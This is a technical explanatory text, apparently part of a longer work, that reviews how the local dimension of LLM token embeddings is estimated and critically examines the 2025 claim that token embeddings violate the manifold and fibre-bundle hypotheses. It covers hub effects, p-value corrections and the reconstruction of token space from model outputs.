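By the global measures in this section, these points look the same as a random cloud, or even more evenly spread. The difference shows only at close range, where each point on the curve has two neighbours, one on each side, at about 3% of the shell's radius. In a random cloud of this size and dimension, the nearest neighbours are more than one radius away.

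## How many dimensions do the tokens near a given token spread over?

Local dimension is a number meant to describe how a token's close neighbours are arranged. The most direct way to estimate it is to draw a ball around the token and record how fast the number of other tokens inside grows with the radius.

### Counting tokens in a growing ball

Let N(r) be the number of other tokens within distance r of the chosen token. As with pointwise dimension in the first section, if the tokens nearby spread evenly over an n-dimensional surface, then

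N(r) ≈ C·r^n, or log N(r) ≈ log C + n·log r.

A plot of log N(r) against log r is then a straight line with slope n. The constant C depends on how densely the tokens lie, and it only moves the line up or down. Two radii are enough for a rough estimate:

n ≈ (log N(r₂) − log N(r₁)) / (log r₂ − log r₁).

Suppose a ball of radius 1 holds 10 tokens and a ball of radius 2 holds 80. Doubling the radius multiplies the count by eight, so the slope is log 8 / log 2 = 3. If the larger ball held 40 tokens, the slope would be 2.

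Robinson and colleagues, who applied this method to token embeddings in 2024, use many radii at once. They sort the distances from a token to all the others, so the k-th distance, r_k, is the radius at which the count reaches k. They then fit a straight line to the points (log r_k, log k). They leave out the smallest counts, where a single token changes the slope a lot, and the largest, where the ball extends into quite different parts of the table. The method works well on shapes of known dimension. With straight-line distances, the median estimate is 0.96 for points on a circle, which has dimension 1, and 1.90 for points on the surface of a sphere, which has dimension 2.

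High slopes are harder to interpret because a vocabulary has so few tokens. At a slope of 16, doubling the radius multiplies the count by 65,536, which is more than GPT-2's whole vocabulary. Any higher slope can only hold over a narrow range of distances. At a slope of 500, the count goes from 10 to 1,000 while the radius grows by less than 1%.

### Bends, gaps and curves in the plot

Real plots are rarely straight. Robinson and colleagues consider a bend, where the slope changes abruptly, a clear sign that the tokens do not lie on a manifold. For example, if a wire is attached to the edge of a disc, the count around a point on the wire first grows with slope 1, then faster once the ball reaches the disc. A plot may also have a gap, a flat stretch where the radius grows but no new tokens enter the ball. This may mean that the nearby tokens belong to separate pieces.

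They read a gradual curve in the plot as curvature of the surface. On a curved surface, the volume of a small ball is

v = K·r^n·(1 − R·r²/(6(n + 2)) + …),

where K is a constant and R is the Ricci scalar curvature, a measure of how the size of small balls differs from that in flat space. The surface of a sphere of radius 1 has n = 2 and R = 2, so the points within distance r cover an area of about πr²·(1 − r²/12), slightly less than a flat disc, and the plot bends downwards. On a saddle-shaped surface, R is negative, a ball holds more than its flat counterpart, and the plot bends upwards.

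Other things can produce the same shapes. A long, narrow strip of paper is flat and two-dimensional everywhere. Yet the count around a point in its middle grows with slope 2 while the ball fits inside the strip, and with slope close to 1 once the ball is much wider than the strip. A manifold with an edge can therefore produce a bend, at least one where the slope falls. (The formal test in the next section allows for this.)

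The curvature estimate is less reliable. Its formula needs distances measured along the surface, but an embedding table gives only straight-line distances. Robinson and colleagues calculate that straight-line distances give R = −0.75 for a circle, where the true value is 0, and R = 0 for the sphere, where the true value is 2. A flat surface would also produce an upward bend if its tokens became denser further from the chosen one.

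### Very different answers for three models

The 2024 study covers GPT-2, Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B, and separates "numeric" tokens, which contain at least one numeric character, from the rest:

| Model | Tokens | How many | Median dimension | Middle half | Median curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Non-numeric | 48,563 | 498 | 384 to 566 | −63 |
| GPT-2 | Numeric | 1,694 | 15.8 | 10.7 to 22.1 | −2.39 |
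| Llemma-7B | Non-numeric | 31,972 | 10.5 | 9.44 to 11.2 | −169 |
| Llemma-7B | Numeric | 44 | 6.84 | 4.92 to 9.07 | −170 |
| Mistral-7B | Non-numeric | 31,985 | 5.64 | 5.14 to 6.07 | −5,036 |
| Mistral-7B | Numeric | 31 | 2.83 | 0.51 to 5.21 | −5,693 |

Most of GPT-2's numeric tokens lie together in one region. In the other two models, nearly half of the numeric tokens are isolated, with an estimated dimension of zero, although 44 and 31 tokens are too few to support a firm conclusion. GPT-2's non-numeric tokens fall into two groups. The low-dimension group is mostly whole words, many about dates and current events. Word fragments become more common as the dimension rises.

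GPT-2's figure of 498 is strange because it is higher than a featureless random cloud filling all 768 dimensions would give. In a cloud of 50,257 normally distributed points, a typical point's 1,000th neighbour is only about 3.5% farther away than its 10th, which gives a slope of about 130. The distances from a GPT-2 token to its neighbours are even more uniform, so something other than a large number of dimensions must be raising the slope.

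The curvature figures are also hard to compare. Doubling the length of every vector in a table leaves its shape unchanged but divides R by four, so −63 for GPT-2 and −5,036 for Mistral-7B are effectively in different units. Robinson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2's numeric tokens lie on a much flatter piece than the others. However, the estimate of R multiplies the measured bend in the plot by 6(n + 2), and n is about 30 times larger for the non-numeric tokens. Dividing out that factor, using the median values, gives 63/3,000 = 0.021 for non-numeric tokens and 2.39/107 = 0.022 for numeric ones. The plots bend by about the same amount, so the difference in curvature comes almost entirely from the difference in estimated dimension.

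### Stratified manifolds

Robinson and colleagues conclude that the tokens of all three models lie on a "stratified manifold", a set made by joining manifolds of different dimensions, called strata. One of their test shapes joins a circular arc, a disc and a solid ball, and the method correctly finds points of dimension 1, 2 and 3 in it.

The evidence for the language models comes from bends in the plots of individual tokens and from changes in dimension between regions. The regions come from t-SNE, which draws a two-dimensional map of the tokens and is designed to keep close neighbours together. The local dimension changes abruptly along a line across the GPT-2 map. This change is weaker evidence than the bends, because t-SNE distorts larger distances and a straight line on the map may not follow any path through the embedding space.

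Even if no single manifold fits the tokens, a stratified space may not describe them well either. In *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025) prove that for any rising line that is made of straight pieces with whole-number slopes and finally levels off, there is a stratified space with a point whose log-log plot is exactly that line. They present the theorem as strengthening the method, but it also means that almost no plot could count against a stratified space, while a bend can count against a smooth manifold.

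The 2024 study also suggests that GPT-2 is bad at arithmetic because its numeric tokens lie so close together that a continuous model treats them as interchangeable. The other two models are much larger and were trained differently, so comparing the three can't distinguish this explanation from many others.

### Counting principal components

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) measures local dimension differently, by running principal component analysis on a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours. This finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The local dimension is the number of these directions needed to account for 95% of the variance.

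For GPT-2 Medium, whose vectors have 1,024 entries, the paper lists fourteen tokens across the range of results. It also gives two random baselines. One uses the token neighbours of random vectors, and the other uses random points whose neighbours belong to the same random cloud. Some of the values are:

| Starting point | Local dimension | Examples of near neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 508 | 57, 58, 54 |
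| police | 577 | Police, cops, Officers |
| Nissan | 599 | Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota |
| Random vector among the tokens | 605 | ranch, aval, neighb |
| Random point in a random cloud | 611 | (none) |
| Z | 616 | ze, zag, Ze |
| ussed | 633 | uss, Magikarp, mathemat |
| oit | 635 | Ire, mathemat, yip |

The absolute values don't support the paper's conclusion that token embeddings lie on a "lower dimensional manifold". All the listed values are well below 1,024, but so are both baselines, and the random cloud has no lower-dimensional structure. If the cloud's variance were equal in every direction, it would take 973 components to account for 95% of it. With only 1,200 points, some directions come out wider than others by chance, so 611 are enough. Half of the listed tokens score higher than both baselines, and the lowest is only 16% below the first baseline.

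They do not refute it either, because even a one-dimensional curve can need hundreds of components if it winds through many directions, as the curve at the end of the previous section does.

The order of the tokens is more informative than the absolute values, and the paper gives it more weight. Tokens with low values have neighbours that belong together, such as two-digit numbers or car makers, while those with high values have loose collections of fragments around them. The paper reports the same trend with 500 or 2,000 neighbours and with thresholds of 80% and 90%. For a random sample of 500 tokens, the values also correlate strongly between many models within the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, though less so within Gemma 2, and chance alone would not produce this agreement.

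Both methods give number tokens some of the lowest dimension estimates in GPT-2 models, though the methods have almost nothing else in common. The estimates seem to reflect whether a token has closely related tokens. The number 56 has dozens, while "oit" has almost none. The fragment "mathemat" is listed as a neighbour of three different tokens with high estimates, which suggests that tokens without close relatives share a set of neighbours instead.

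### Rebuilding a token from its neighbours

A related test asks whether different models give a token the same surroundings. For each token i, *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* finds the weights w_j, adding up to 1, that make the weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours come as close as possible to the token itself. In symbols, they minimise

|e_i − Σ w_j e_j|², with Σ w_j = 1.

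In the four-token table from the first section, the two nearest neighbours of a are b and ab, at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The best weights are ½ and ½, which give the origin, one unit away from a. Rotating, shifting or rescaling the whole table leaves the weights unchanged, so we can compare the weights between models whose vectors have different lengths.

For most tokens, the weights are very similar across models of the same family, including Gemma 2. A few tokens have a similarity of zero, and the paper suggests that these may be under-trained tokens, whose vectors are close to random.

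Much of the similarity may reflect agreement about which tokens are neighbours. The comparison covers the whole vocabulary, with a weight of zero for every token outside the ten neighbours. If all ten weights were equal, two models that shared seven of the ten neighbours would have a cosine similarity of 0.7. That agreement is weak evidence about dimension, because any set of points has best weights, even if no weighted sum of the points comes near the target.

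### Why the distance range matters

In their 2025 paper, Robinson and colleagues estimate the slope twice for each token, once at small radii and once at larger ones. The medians show how much depends on this choice:

| Model | Small radii | Larger radii |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 108 | 5 |

The value of 4,096 for Llemma-7B is probably a ceiling, since it equals the number of columns in the embedding matrix and both quartiles are also 4,096. In the earlier study's plots for Llemma-7B, roughly the nearest 100 neighbours of each token shown are all at the same distance, which makes the plot vertical and could push the estimate to that ceiling. Leaving out those 100 neighbours gave the 2024 median of 10.5. The earlier study left out 150 neighbours for Mistral-7B but only 10 for GPT-2, so the difference between 498 dimensions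 in GPT-2 and about 6 or 10 in the others is partly due to using different ranges of neighbours.

One interpretation is the narrow strip again, with many dimensions of small-scale "thickness" around a simpler large-scale shape. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) offers a more mundane explanation, based on differences in length. Suppose that the token vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another and that most have length 1, so that any two of these are about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. If a few hundred others have length 0.1, each is about √(1 + 0.01) ≈ 1.005 from every long vector. The short vectors are then the nearest neighbours of all the long ones, which makes them a "hub", a small set of points that are close neighbours of a great many others. As a ball grows around a long vector, the short vectors enter it almost simultaneously, so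 the count of tokens inside rises sharply and so does the slope, whatever the dimension of the rest of the table.

Even a vector of length 0.75 would be 1.25 from the long ones, which is closer than the 1.41 between two long ones. In GPT-2, the shortest 1% of vectors have at most about three quarters of the median length. These vectors mostly belong to frequent tokens, which fits the previous section's pattern of rare tokens having longer vectors in tied tables trained with Adam.

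To test the explanation, Quemy ran the 2025 code on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, then removed the shortest tenth of the vocabulary and ran it again. The median at small radii fell from 507 to 41. Before the removal, 82% of tokens had a dimension above 300, and afterwards none did. At larger radii the median hardly moved, from 46 to 57. (The small-radius median starts at 507 instead of 389 because Quemy used a different sample and the code's default range of radii.)

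This is strong evidence that the very high values in GPT-2 come from the hub. With a different estimator, based on each token's 20 nearest neighbours, removing the short vectors lowered the estimated dimension of 93.5% of the remaining tokens, so the median did not fall just because high-scoring tokens were gone. Rescaling all vectors to the same length lowered that estimator's median from 52 to 24, the same drop as removing the short vectors. The hub would also explain why numeric tokens score so low, since they are closer to other numbers than to the hub.

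### How many neighbours, and how many tokens

Some estimators use only a few neighbours. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki, 2025) uses five. It averages log(r₅/r_j) over the first four, where r_j is the distance to the jth nearest neighbour, and takes the reciprocal as the estimated dimension. If the five distances are 0.90, 0.94, 0.97, 0.99 and 1.00, the average is 0.052 and the estimate is about 19. If the gaps between them are ten times smaller, so that the distances run from 0.990 to 1.000, the estimate rises to about 199. Because small differences in distance change the estimate a lot, this kind of estimator is sensitive to a hub.

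Using this method, Kataiwa and colleagues estimated that the dimension of the embedding table in the Pythia family grows from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion. Quemy reproduced both figures, but after he removed the shortest tenth of the vectors, the estimates fell to 10 and 17. Removing a random tenth of the vectors from the smaller Pythia models slightly raised the estimates. So most of the apparent growth comes from a more pronounced tail of short vectors in the larger models.

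The number of neighbours can also limit the estimated dimension directly. Any set of m points fits in a flat space of m − 1 dimensions, so principal component analysis on 500 neighbours cannot give more than 499. The value of 508 for the token 56 was possible only because the calculation used 1,200 neighbours.

The estimate is usually too low when the whole dataset has too few points. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) reports that underestimation is widespread for high-dimensional data, and explains that the number of points needed to explore a region fully grows exponentially with its dimension. For example, Kataiwa and colleagues' method gave a baseline estimate of 130 for 100,000 random points in 300 dimensions. It gave about 25 for Word2Vec and GloVe, two well-known sets of 300-entry word vectors. The true figure for the word vectors could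 be higher, but the gap between 25 and 130 suggests that they have more local structure than a random cloud.

In tables with a hub, using fewer tokens can instead raise the estimated dimension. Quemy took random samples from the Pythia-160M table and estimated the dimension from each token's two nearest neighbours. The median estimate was 161 with 1,000 tokens, 78 with 4,000 and 28 with 16,000, compared with 14 for the whole table. This is probably because a small sample omits most of a token's closely related tokens, so its nearest neighbours are in the hub.

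The estimate also depends on whether one fixes the radii or the neighbour counts. Curry and colleagues compared the two on about 4,500 internal vectors from a game-playing model, each representing an image of the game. When they fitted the slope between radii of 40 and 60, the dimensions ranged from 6 to 45, apart from some zeros where too few neighbours fell in that range. When they fitted it between the 50th and 90th neighbours, almost none exceeded 21. Fixing the radii keeps the distances the same for every point, but may leave hardly any neighbours to count in sparse regions. Fixing the counts avoids that shortage by including neighbours that are much further away.

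## Can one test whether the tokens were drawn from a smooth surface?

An estimate of local dimension always produces a number, even if the tokens don't lie on a surface. A statistical test instead assumes that the tokens come from a smooth surface, derives how the counts around each token should then behave, and flags the tokens whose counts don't fit. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson et al., NeurIPS 2025) introduces such a test and applies it to every token in GPT-2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

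The test takes the support hypothesis for granted and examines only the shape of the support.

### The two null hypotheses

A null hypothesis is the assumption that a test is designed to reject. The first null hypothesis here is that the tokens near a given token come from a manifold whose reach is larger than the balls used for counting. As the first section explained, requiring a minimum reach rules out curves and surfaces that pass through every token only by bending very sharply.

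The second hypothesis is looser and allows the surface some thickness by treating it as a fibre bundle. A fibre bundle is a "base" surface with a copy of the same small shape, the "fibre", attached at every point. In a long strip of paper, for example, the length is the base and the width is the fibre. The fibres may twist along the base, as in a Möbius band, but they must all have the same shape and dimension.

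The strip is itself a two-dimensional manifold with an edge, but the fibre bundle adds a second scale, so the set can look two-dimensional close up and one-dimensional from further away. Robinson and colleagues suggest treating the base as signal and the fibre as noise. A manifold is the special case in which each fibre is a single point, so any token that rules out a fibre bundle also rules out a manifold.

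### What a change of slope means

Their first theorem describes how the share of probability inside a ball, μ(B(x, r)), grows with the radius r. Let p be the dimension of the whole bundle and q the dimension of its base, so that q is at most p. Each token x then has a radius ρ, no larger than the reach, such that for small r

μ(B(x, r)) = O(r^p) if r ≤ ρ,

μ(B(x, r)) = μ(B(x, ρ)) + O((r − ρ)^q) if r > ρ.

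Here O(r^p) is a quantity that grows no faster than a fixed multiple of r^p. At radius ρ, the ball starts to stick out through the sides of the fibres, like a growing disc that reaches the edges of the strip. Robinson and colleagues conclude that a plot of log count against log radius should have slope p up to ρ and slope q beyond it, where q is no greater than p.

If balls of radius 1, 2 and 4 around a token hold 10, 40 and 80 other tokens, the slope of log count against log radius is 2 and then 1, which fits a strip. If the balls hold 10, 20 and 80, the slope is 1 and then 2, as it is for a point on a wire that leads into a disc. That shape is not a fibre bundle, because the wire has no width, unlike the disc, and so their fibres differ. An abrupt rise in slope therefore counts against both the manifold and fibre bundle hypotheses, while an abrupt fall counts against only the manifold hypothesis.

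Robinson and colleagues illustrate this with plots for three GPT-2 tokens. In the plots for # and $, the slope falls at the marked corners, which a fibre bundle allows. This does not prove that the tokens near # or $ form a fibre bundle, because a set with another shape could produce the same plot. The plot for ¢ has two corners, and the slope rises at one of them. They still do not reject the hypothesis for ¢, because the p-value, the probability of seeing a change this large if the hypothesis were true, is above their threshold of 0.001.

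The medians in the previous section suggest that slopes fall around most tokens, but a gradual fall does not trigger the test. To find abrupt changes, the procedure estimates the slope at each radius from the neighbouring points on the plot. It then applies a constant-false-alarm-rate detector, a radar technique that compares each jump with the size of the fluctuations around it. A blog post on the paper, *Literature Review*, describes a check on artificial shapes in which the manifold test accepted a sphere and rejected a cusped surface at its cusp.

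### Which tokens failed

Very few tokens fail either test:

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Fibre-bundle rejections, small radii | Fibre-bundle rejections, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's appendix lists every rejection. GPT-2's list has 68 entries, but "laughable" and "Thankfully" each appear twice with different p-values, so it seems to cover 66 different tokens. GPT-2's fibre-bundle rejections include "Xan", "nuance", "affect", "Malaysian", "donor" and the fragments "aunder" and "rodu". Llemma-7B's only fibre-bundle rejection is "pax", and Mistral-7B's three are "monitor", "änge" and "НО".

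Robinson and colleagues describe GPT-2's irregular tokens as ones that can only begin a word. The list marks about two thirds of its entries that way, which may not be unusual, since most of GPT-2's tokens begin with a space. They describe Pythia's irregular tokens as nearly all word fragments or short strings with little meaning of their own, but about half of the 54 are whole words, among them "psychotic", "Hebrew", "chairman" and "grazing".

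A single token can prevent the whole set from being a manifold, just as a figure of eight is not a manifold because of its one crossing. The claim that no model's tokens form a manifold therefore holds if at least one rejection per model is genuine, even if most of the vocabulary passes the test.

### How many rejections would chance produce?

A test with a threshold of 0.001 rejects a true hypothesis up to once in a thousand tries. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so about 50 of them could fail by chance even if all its tokens came from a manifold.

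Robinson and colleagues write that they corrected for this with the Holm–Bonferroni procedure. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.001/n, where n is the number of tests, the next with 0.001/(n − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If applied properly, it keeps the probability of any false rejection in the whole vocabulary below 0.001.

It is unclear whether the listed p-values already include the correction. If they do, all the rejections stand. If they don't, the smallest p-value for GPT-2 would have to be below 0.001/50,257, or 2.0 × 10⁻⁸. The smallest listed is 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, for "Xan", so GPT-2 would have no rejections, and neither would Mistral-7B or Pythia-6.9B. The only rejection left in the four models would be "clojure" in Llemma-7B.

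The totals look more like uncorrected figures. The table compares them with the numbers that chance would give at one test per token:

| Model | Listed below 0.001 | Expected by chance | Listed below 0.00001 | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 68 | 50 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Llemma-7B | 33 | 32 | 6 | 0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 32 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 54 | 50 | 4 | 0.5 |

If the listed values were corrected ones, it would be quite a coincidence for all four totals to be so close to the chance level. Robinson and colleagues also report that their results hardly depend on the threshold. But on their list, lowering the threshold to 0.0005 would cut GPT-2's rejections from 68 to 44, and lowering it to 0.0001 would leave 11.

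But the last two columns show 18 very small p-values, and chance alone would give fewer than two. If the listed values are uncorrected, seven tokens survive a Holm–Bonferroni correction at the more conventional level of 0.05, with at least one in every model: "Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2, "clojure", "agu" and a Cyrillic token in Llemma-7B, "CV" in Mistral-7B and "psychotic" in Pythia-6.9B. For the fibre-bundle test, only "Xan" survives.

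The general claim about manifolds holds on either reading, provided that the detector's p-values are accurate so far out in the tail. On the less favourable reading, however, most of the tokens on the lists are there by chance, and any explanation of why "donor" or "swat" is irregular would be explaining noise. The claim that GPT-2, Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B all violate the fibre-bundle hypothesis would then hold only for GPT-2.

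In an early draft, Robinson and colleagues called the token subspace "provably not a fiber bundle". In the published abstract, they write more cautiously that "the evidence suggests" it is not one.

### Rejection without a singular point

A singular point, or singularity, is a place where a set stops looking like flat space of a fixed dimension, such as the crossing in a figure of eight. The test can reject even without a singularity, because a smooth surface that bends sharply or folds back close to itself can also fail. On their conference poster, Robinson and colleagues conclude that the tokens are not samples "from a low curvature manifold nor from a fiber bundle".

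Consider a smooth curve shaped like a hairpin, with two long parallel arms one unit apart joined by a semicircular bend. A point midway between the arms is equally close to both, so the reach is only ½. For a token on one arm, far from the bend, the count grows with slope 1 until the radius is 1. The other arm then enters the ball and the slope jumps. Beyond that radius, the slope is r/√(r² − 1), which is 2.4 at a radius of 1.1 and 1.15 at a radius of 2. The abrupt rise would lead the test to reject both hypotheses, although the curve has no singular points.

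Uneven density can have a similar effect. For example, a flat sheet might have one token per unit of area, plus a clump of 100 extra tokens spread over a disc of radius 1. Around the token in the middle of the clump, the slope starts at 2. It drops to 0.06 just outside the clump, because hardly any new tokens enter the ball as it grows. By a radius of 20 the slope has climbed back to 1.85, although the sheet is two-dimensional throughout.

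Real embedding tables contain many clumps, such as the variants of one word and the hub of short vectors that Quemy found in GPT-2. Nobody seems to have rerun the manifold test without the short vectors. If removing them eliminated most of the 68 rejections, the irregularity would lie in the lengths of the vectors.

Another problem is that the theorem does not imply the rule that slopes never rise. The theorem sets upper limits on how fast the count grows, and an upper limit does not by itself fix the slope. For a token at distance 1 from the straight edge of a large flat sheet, the slope is 2 up to a radius of 1, falls to about 1.64 at 1.6, and then climbs back towards 2, reaching 1.89 at a radius of 10. This sheet is a manifold with boundary, which the second hypothesis is meant to include. The detector might well ignore such a gradual climb, but a rising slope is a less clear sign of a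 broken fibre bundle than the rule implies.

Llemma-7B raises a further doubt about the small radii. Its median slope there is 4,096, compared with 10.5 in the 2024 study, but 4,096 is probably a ceiling, as the previous section explained. An early draft of the 2025 paper listed the slope as more than a million, which is impossible for vectors with 4,096 coordinates. In *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, Robinson and colleagues interpret the near-vertical part of one Llemma-7B plot as a high-dimensional sphere with a radius of about 1.2, attached as a fibre to a simpler surface. But the plot shows only that many tokens lie at almost the same distance, which nearly perpendicular vectors of similar length would also produce. A plot that starts this steeply can hardly become steeper, which may be why Llemma-7B has no fibre-bundle rejections at small radii.

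### Are the irregular tokens words with several meanings?

Robinson and colleagues offer a linguistic explanation, which they take from *Topology of word embeddings* by Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020). Many words have more than one sense but only one vector. If "monitor" the screen belongs with one group of words and "monitor" the verb with another, a single point has to belong to both groups. If each group forms its own smooth surface, the two surfaces meet at that point and the set is singular there, like two sheets of paper stapled at one spot.

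The poster shows the neighbourhood of the token "ember" in Mistral-7B, plotted in three principal components, with a pinch point where adverbial suffixes such as "ly" meet other word fragments. The picture is suggestive, but projecting 4,096 dimensions onto three can create pinches and cusps that are absent from the full space, just as the shadow of a bent wire can cross itself when the wire does not.

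The paper supports the explanation with tokens from the fibre-bundle list. "Affect", "monitor" and "wins" can each be a noun or a verb, and "wins" also begins "winsome". Adding an "l" to the start of "aunder" makes "launder", which people do to both clothes and money.

Examples like these are easy to find because so many English words have several senses. Showing a link between ambiguity and irregularity would require comparing the irregular tokens with ordinary ones of similar frequency, which the paper does not do. The same list contains "Malaysian", "Thankfully", "nuance" and "laughable", which are about as unambiguous as English words get. Familiar ambiguous words such as "bank", "bat" and "spring" are missing from all four models' lists. If having several meanings were enough to make a token singular, a sensitive test should find thousands of singular tokens in each model.

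The comparison between Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B also fits the explanation poorly. Robinson and colleagues describe the two vocabularies as identical, and "monitor" is equally ambiguous in both. Yet the two sets of irregular tokens share no tokens, leaving aside some foreign characters that the lists do not identify. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to training, which they think leaves a distinctive pattern in each embedding table. But sets of 33 and 40 tokens picked at random from 32,016 would also rarely overlap, since they would share only 0.04 tokens on average.

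### Can the layers smooth the irregularities away?

If some tokens are singular, the model's layers might still remove the irregularity, because the surrounding words usually show which sense of "monitor" the writer meant. Robinson and colleagues' second theorem gives conditions under which the irregularity reappears once one collects enough of the model's output.

The argument relies on the fact that a smooth shape of dimension k almost always avoids crossing itself in a space of more than 2k dimensions. When it does not cross itself, the map that placed it there preserves its topology. For example, a loop of string pressed flat on a table may cross itself, and nudging it slightly along the table may not undo the crossing. In three dimensions, almost any slight nudge separates the strands.

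Now let the context window, the longest text the model can take in, hold w tokens, and suppose that all the tokens lie in some manifold of dimension d. A full prompt then has wd dimensions of freedom. Someone who records the probabilities at m output positions obtains up to ℓ independent numbers from each, where ℓ is the width of the embedding table (the earlier sections called it d). The record preserves the shape of the set of prompts if 2wd < mℓ, or

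m > 2wd/ℓ,

with m no larger than w. A singular point among the prompts is then still singular among the outputs.

For Mistral-7B, the median small-radius dimension is 48. Using this as d, with a window of w = 4,096 tokens and ℓ = 4,096 columns, 2wd/ℓ is 96, so 97 output tokens are enough. Doubling the window to 8,192 would raise the number to 193. A longer context delays the point at which the irregularity must show up, but does not remove the irregularity.

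However, 48 is only the median estimate of dimension for Mistral-7B's tokens, and the theorem needs a manifold that contains all of them. Where surfaces meet or cross, that manifold may also need more dimensions than any one of the surfaces has. In their work on structured prompts, Robinson and colleagues allow for this by doubling the largest dimension they found. Doubling 48 would raise the 97 tokens to 193.

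Two of the four models cannot meet the condition with their small-radius medians. Since m cannot exceed w, 2d must be less than ℓ. In GPT-2, 2 × 389 is 778, just over the 768 columns. In Llemma-7B, 2 × 4,096 is twice the number of columns. The larger-radius medians of 14 and 11 would easily satisfy the condition, but they leave out whatever structure appears at small radii.

The word "almost" also limits the argument. The theorem covers generic models, meaning all smooth functions outside a topologically negligible set. But training tunes a fixed architecture for a purpose rather than choosing a smooth function at random, and the functions that an architecture can express are a tiny part of all the smooth ones. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that a trained model preserves the shape of its inputs, but does not prove it for any particular model.

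Preserving topology is also a weak guarantee. Stretching or squashing a figure of eight preserves its topology, even if one loop becomes a billion times smaller than the other. The theorem puts no lower limit on the size of the irregularity in the output, so it could be too small to measure. For a finite token set, as the first section noted, preserving topology only means that different inputs have different outputs.

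### Recovering the token space from prompts

In their work on structured prompts, Robinson and colleagues came close to testing whether the output preserves the geometry of the embedding table. They tried to reconstruct Llemma-7B's token space without looking at the table, then checked the result against it.

They gave the model one token as the entire prompt and had it generate 30 tokens in response. They repeated this many times, clearing the context each time, to estimate the three highest probabilities at each position, ignoring which tokens those were. These 90 probabilities (30 × 3) became the token's new coordinates. Doing this for all 32,016 tokens took 13 hours on a laptop. Some responses read like fragments of real documents. Given only "ot", for example, the model continued with "ally, the same as the one in the previous section."

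Only one token varies here, so the condition is much easier to satisfy than for a full context window. The earlier study found no piece of Llemma-7B's token space with more than 14 dimensions. Robinson and colleagues doubled that to 28 to be safe, and 2 × 28 = 56 is less than 90.

It is too hard to test directly whether two spaces are homeomorphic, so they checked only whether the dimension was preserved. It mostly was: the estimates from the responses cluster around 10, close to the larger-radius dimensions in the original table. They also tried two other ways of recording the output on a sample of 200 tokens, half of them chosen for an unusually low dimension in the original table. All three methods separated the low-dimensional tokens from the rest, though the estimates were more scattered than in the table and shifted towards the overall median. This is decent evidence that tokens with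 few neighbours in the table also tend to produce responses with few close matches.

It is much weaker evidence that the two spaces have the same topology, because a line, a circle and a figure of eight all have dimension 1 at almost every point, though their topologies differ. The estimates would also be more convincing with a control, such as the same calculation on a table with its rows shuffled.

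In the original table, most Llemma-7B tokens have a plot with two distinct slopes that meet at a corner. In the coordinates built from responses, the corners are no longer clearly visible, and Robinson and colleagues assign each token a single dimension. They suggest that the small-radius structure is mostly noise with little influence on the responses. Sampling error in the probabilities could also have blurred it. Under either explanation, the only attempt to reconstruct the token space from a model's output did not recover the corners, which the manifold test uses to detect irregularities.

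### Unstable outputs

The manifold paper's practical claim is that irregular tokens make a model less predictable. Robinson and colleagues write that if two prompts have the same meaning, the one that contains an irregular token will probably get a less stable response. They predict this from the geometry and leave the experiments that would test it to future work. The poster is more tentative. It says irregular tokens "may result in instabilities" and suggests that they could help to explain glitch tokens, though the glitch tokens SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan are not on the GPT-2 list.

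*Literature Review* also warns that a tiny change to the vector for "ember" could cause a disproportionate jump inside the model. The theorems do not imply this. They assume that the layers compute a smooth function, and how quickly its output changes near "ember" depends on the function's slope at that vector. Moving the other tokens to turn the cusp into a flat sheet or a crossing would not alter the model's response to a small change in "ember".

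The case for instability is better when one token is swapped for another. If a token sits where several sheets meet, its nearest neighbours may include words from different groups, so replacing it with a neighbour could change the meaning in more ways than usual. One could test this by replacing irregular and regular tokens with their nearest neighbours in many prompts and comparing how much the output probabilities change. The two sets of tokens would need to match in frequency, vector length and distance to the replacement, because rare and under-trained tokens can produce erratic output for reasons unrelated to singularities.

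## What does a model do with vectors that are not tokens?

The layers of a language model accept any vector with d entries, but ordinary text supplies only V different input vectors, one for each token. Training uses only these vectors as inputs. Researchers can test other vectors by skipping the lookup and inserting them directly. The results bear on the support hypothesis, because if the tokens were a sample from a continuous set of meanings, at least some of the vectors between them should also have meanings.

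### What continuity guarantees

Take a question with one word missing, and let f(x) be the probability that the model answers "yes" when the vector x fills the gap. A straight path from token A to token B is

x(s) = (1 − s)·e_A + s·e_B,

with s running from 0 to 1. Since f is continuous, it cannot jump. If "yes" has a probability of 0.9 at A and 0.1 at B, it takes every value in between somewhere along the path. The same is true of a network with random weights, so a gradual change from one answer to another is no evidence that the vectors along the way have a meaning.

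Continuity does not guarantee that a vector between two tokens has a stable meaning. As the input moves from one token's embedding to the other's, the whole change in output could happen within a thousandth of the path, or the output could turn to gibberish in the middle. The same vector could also act as a noun in one sentence and as a comma in the next. Showing that it has a stable meaning requires sensible answers that agree across many prompts.

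### Blending apples and bananas

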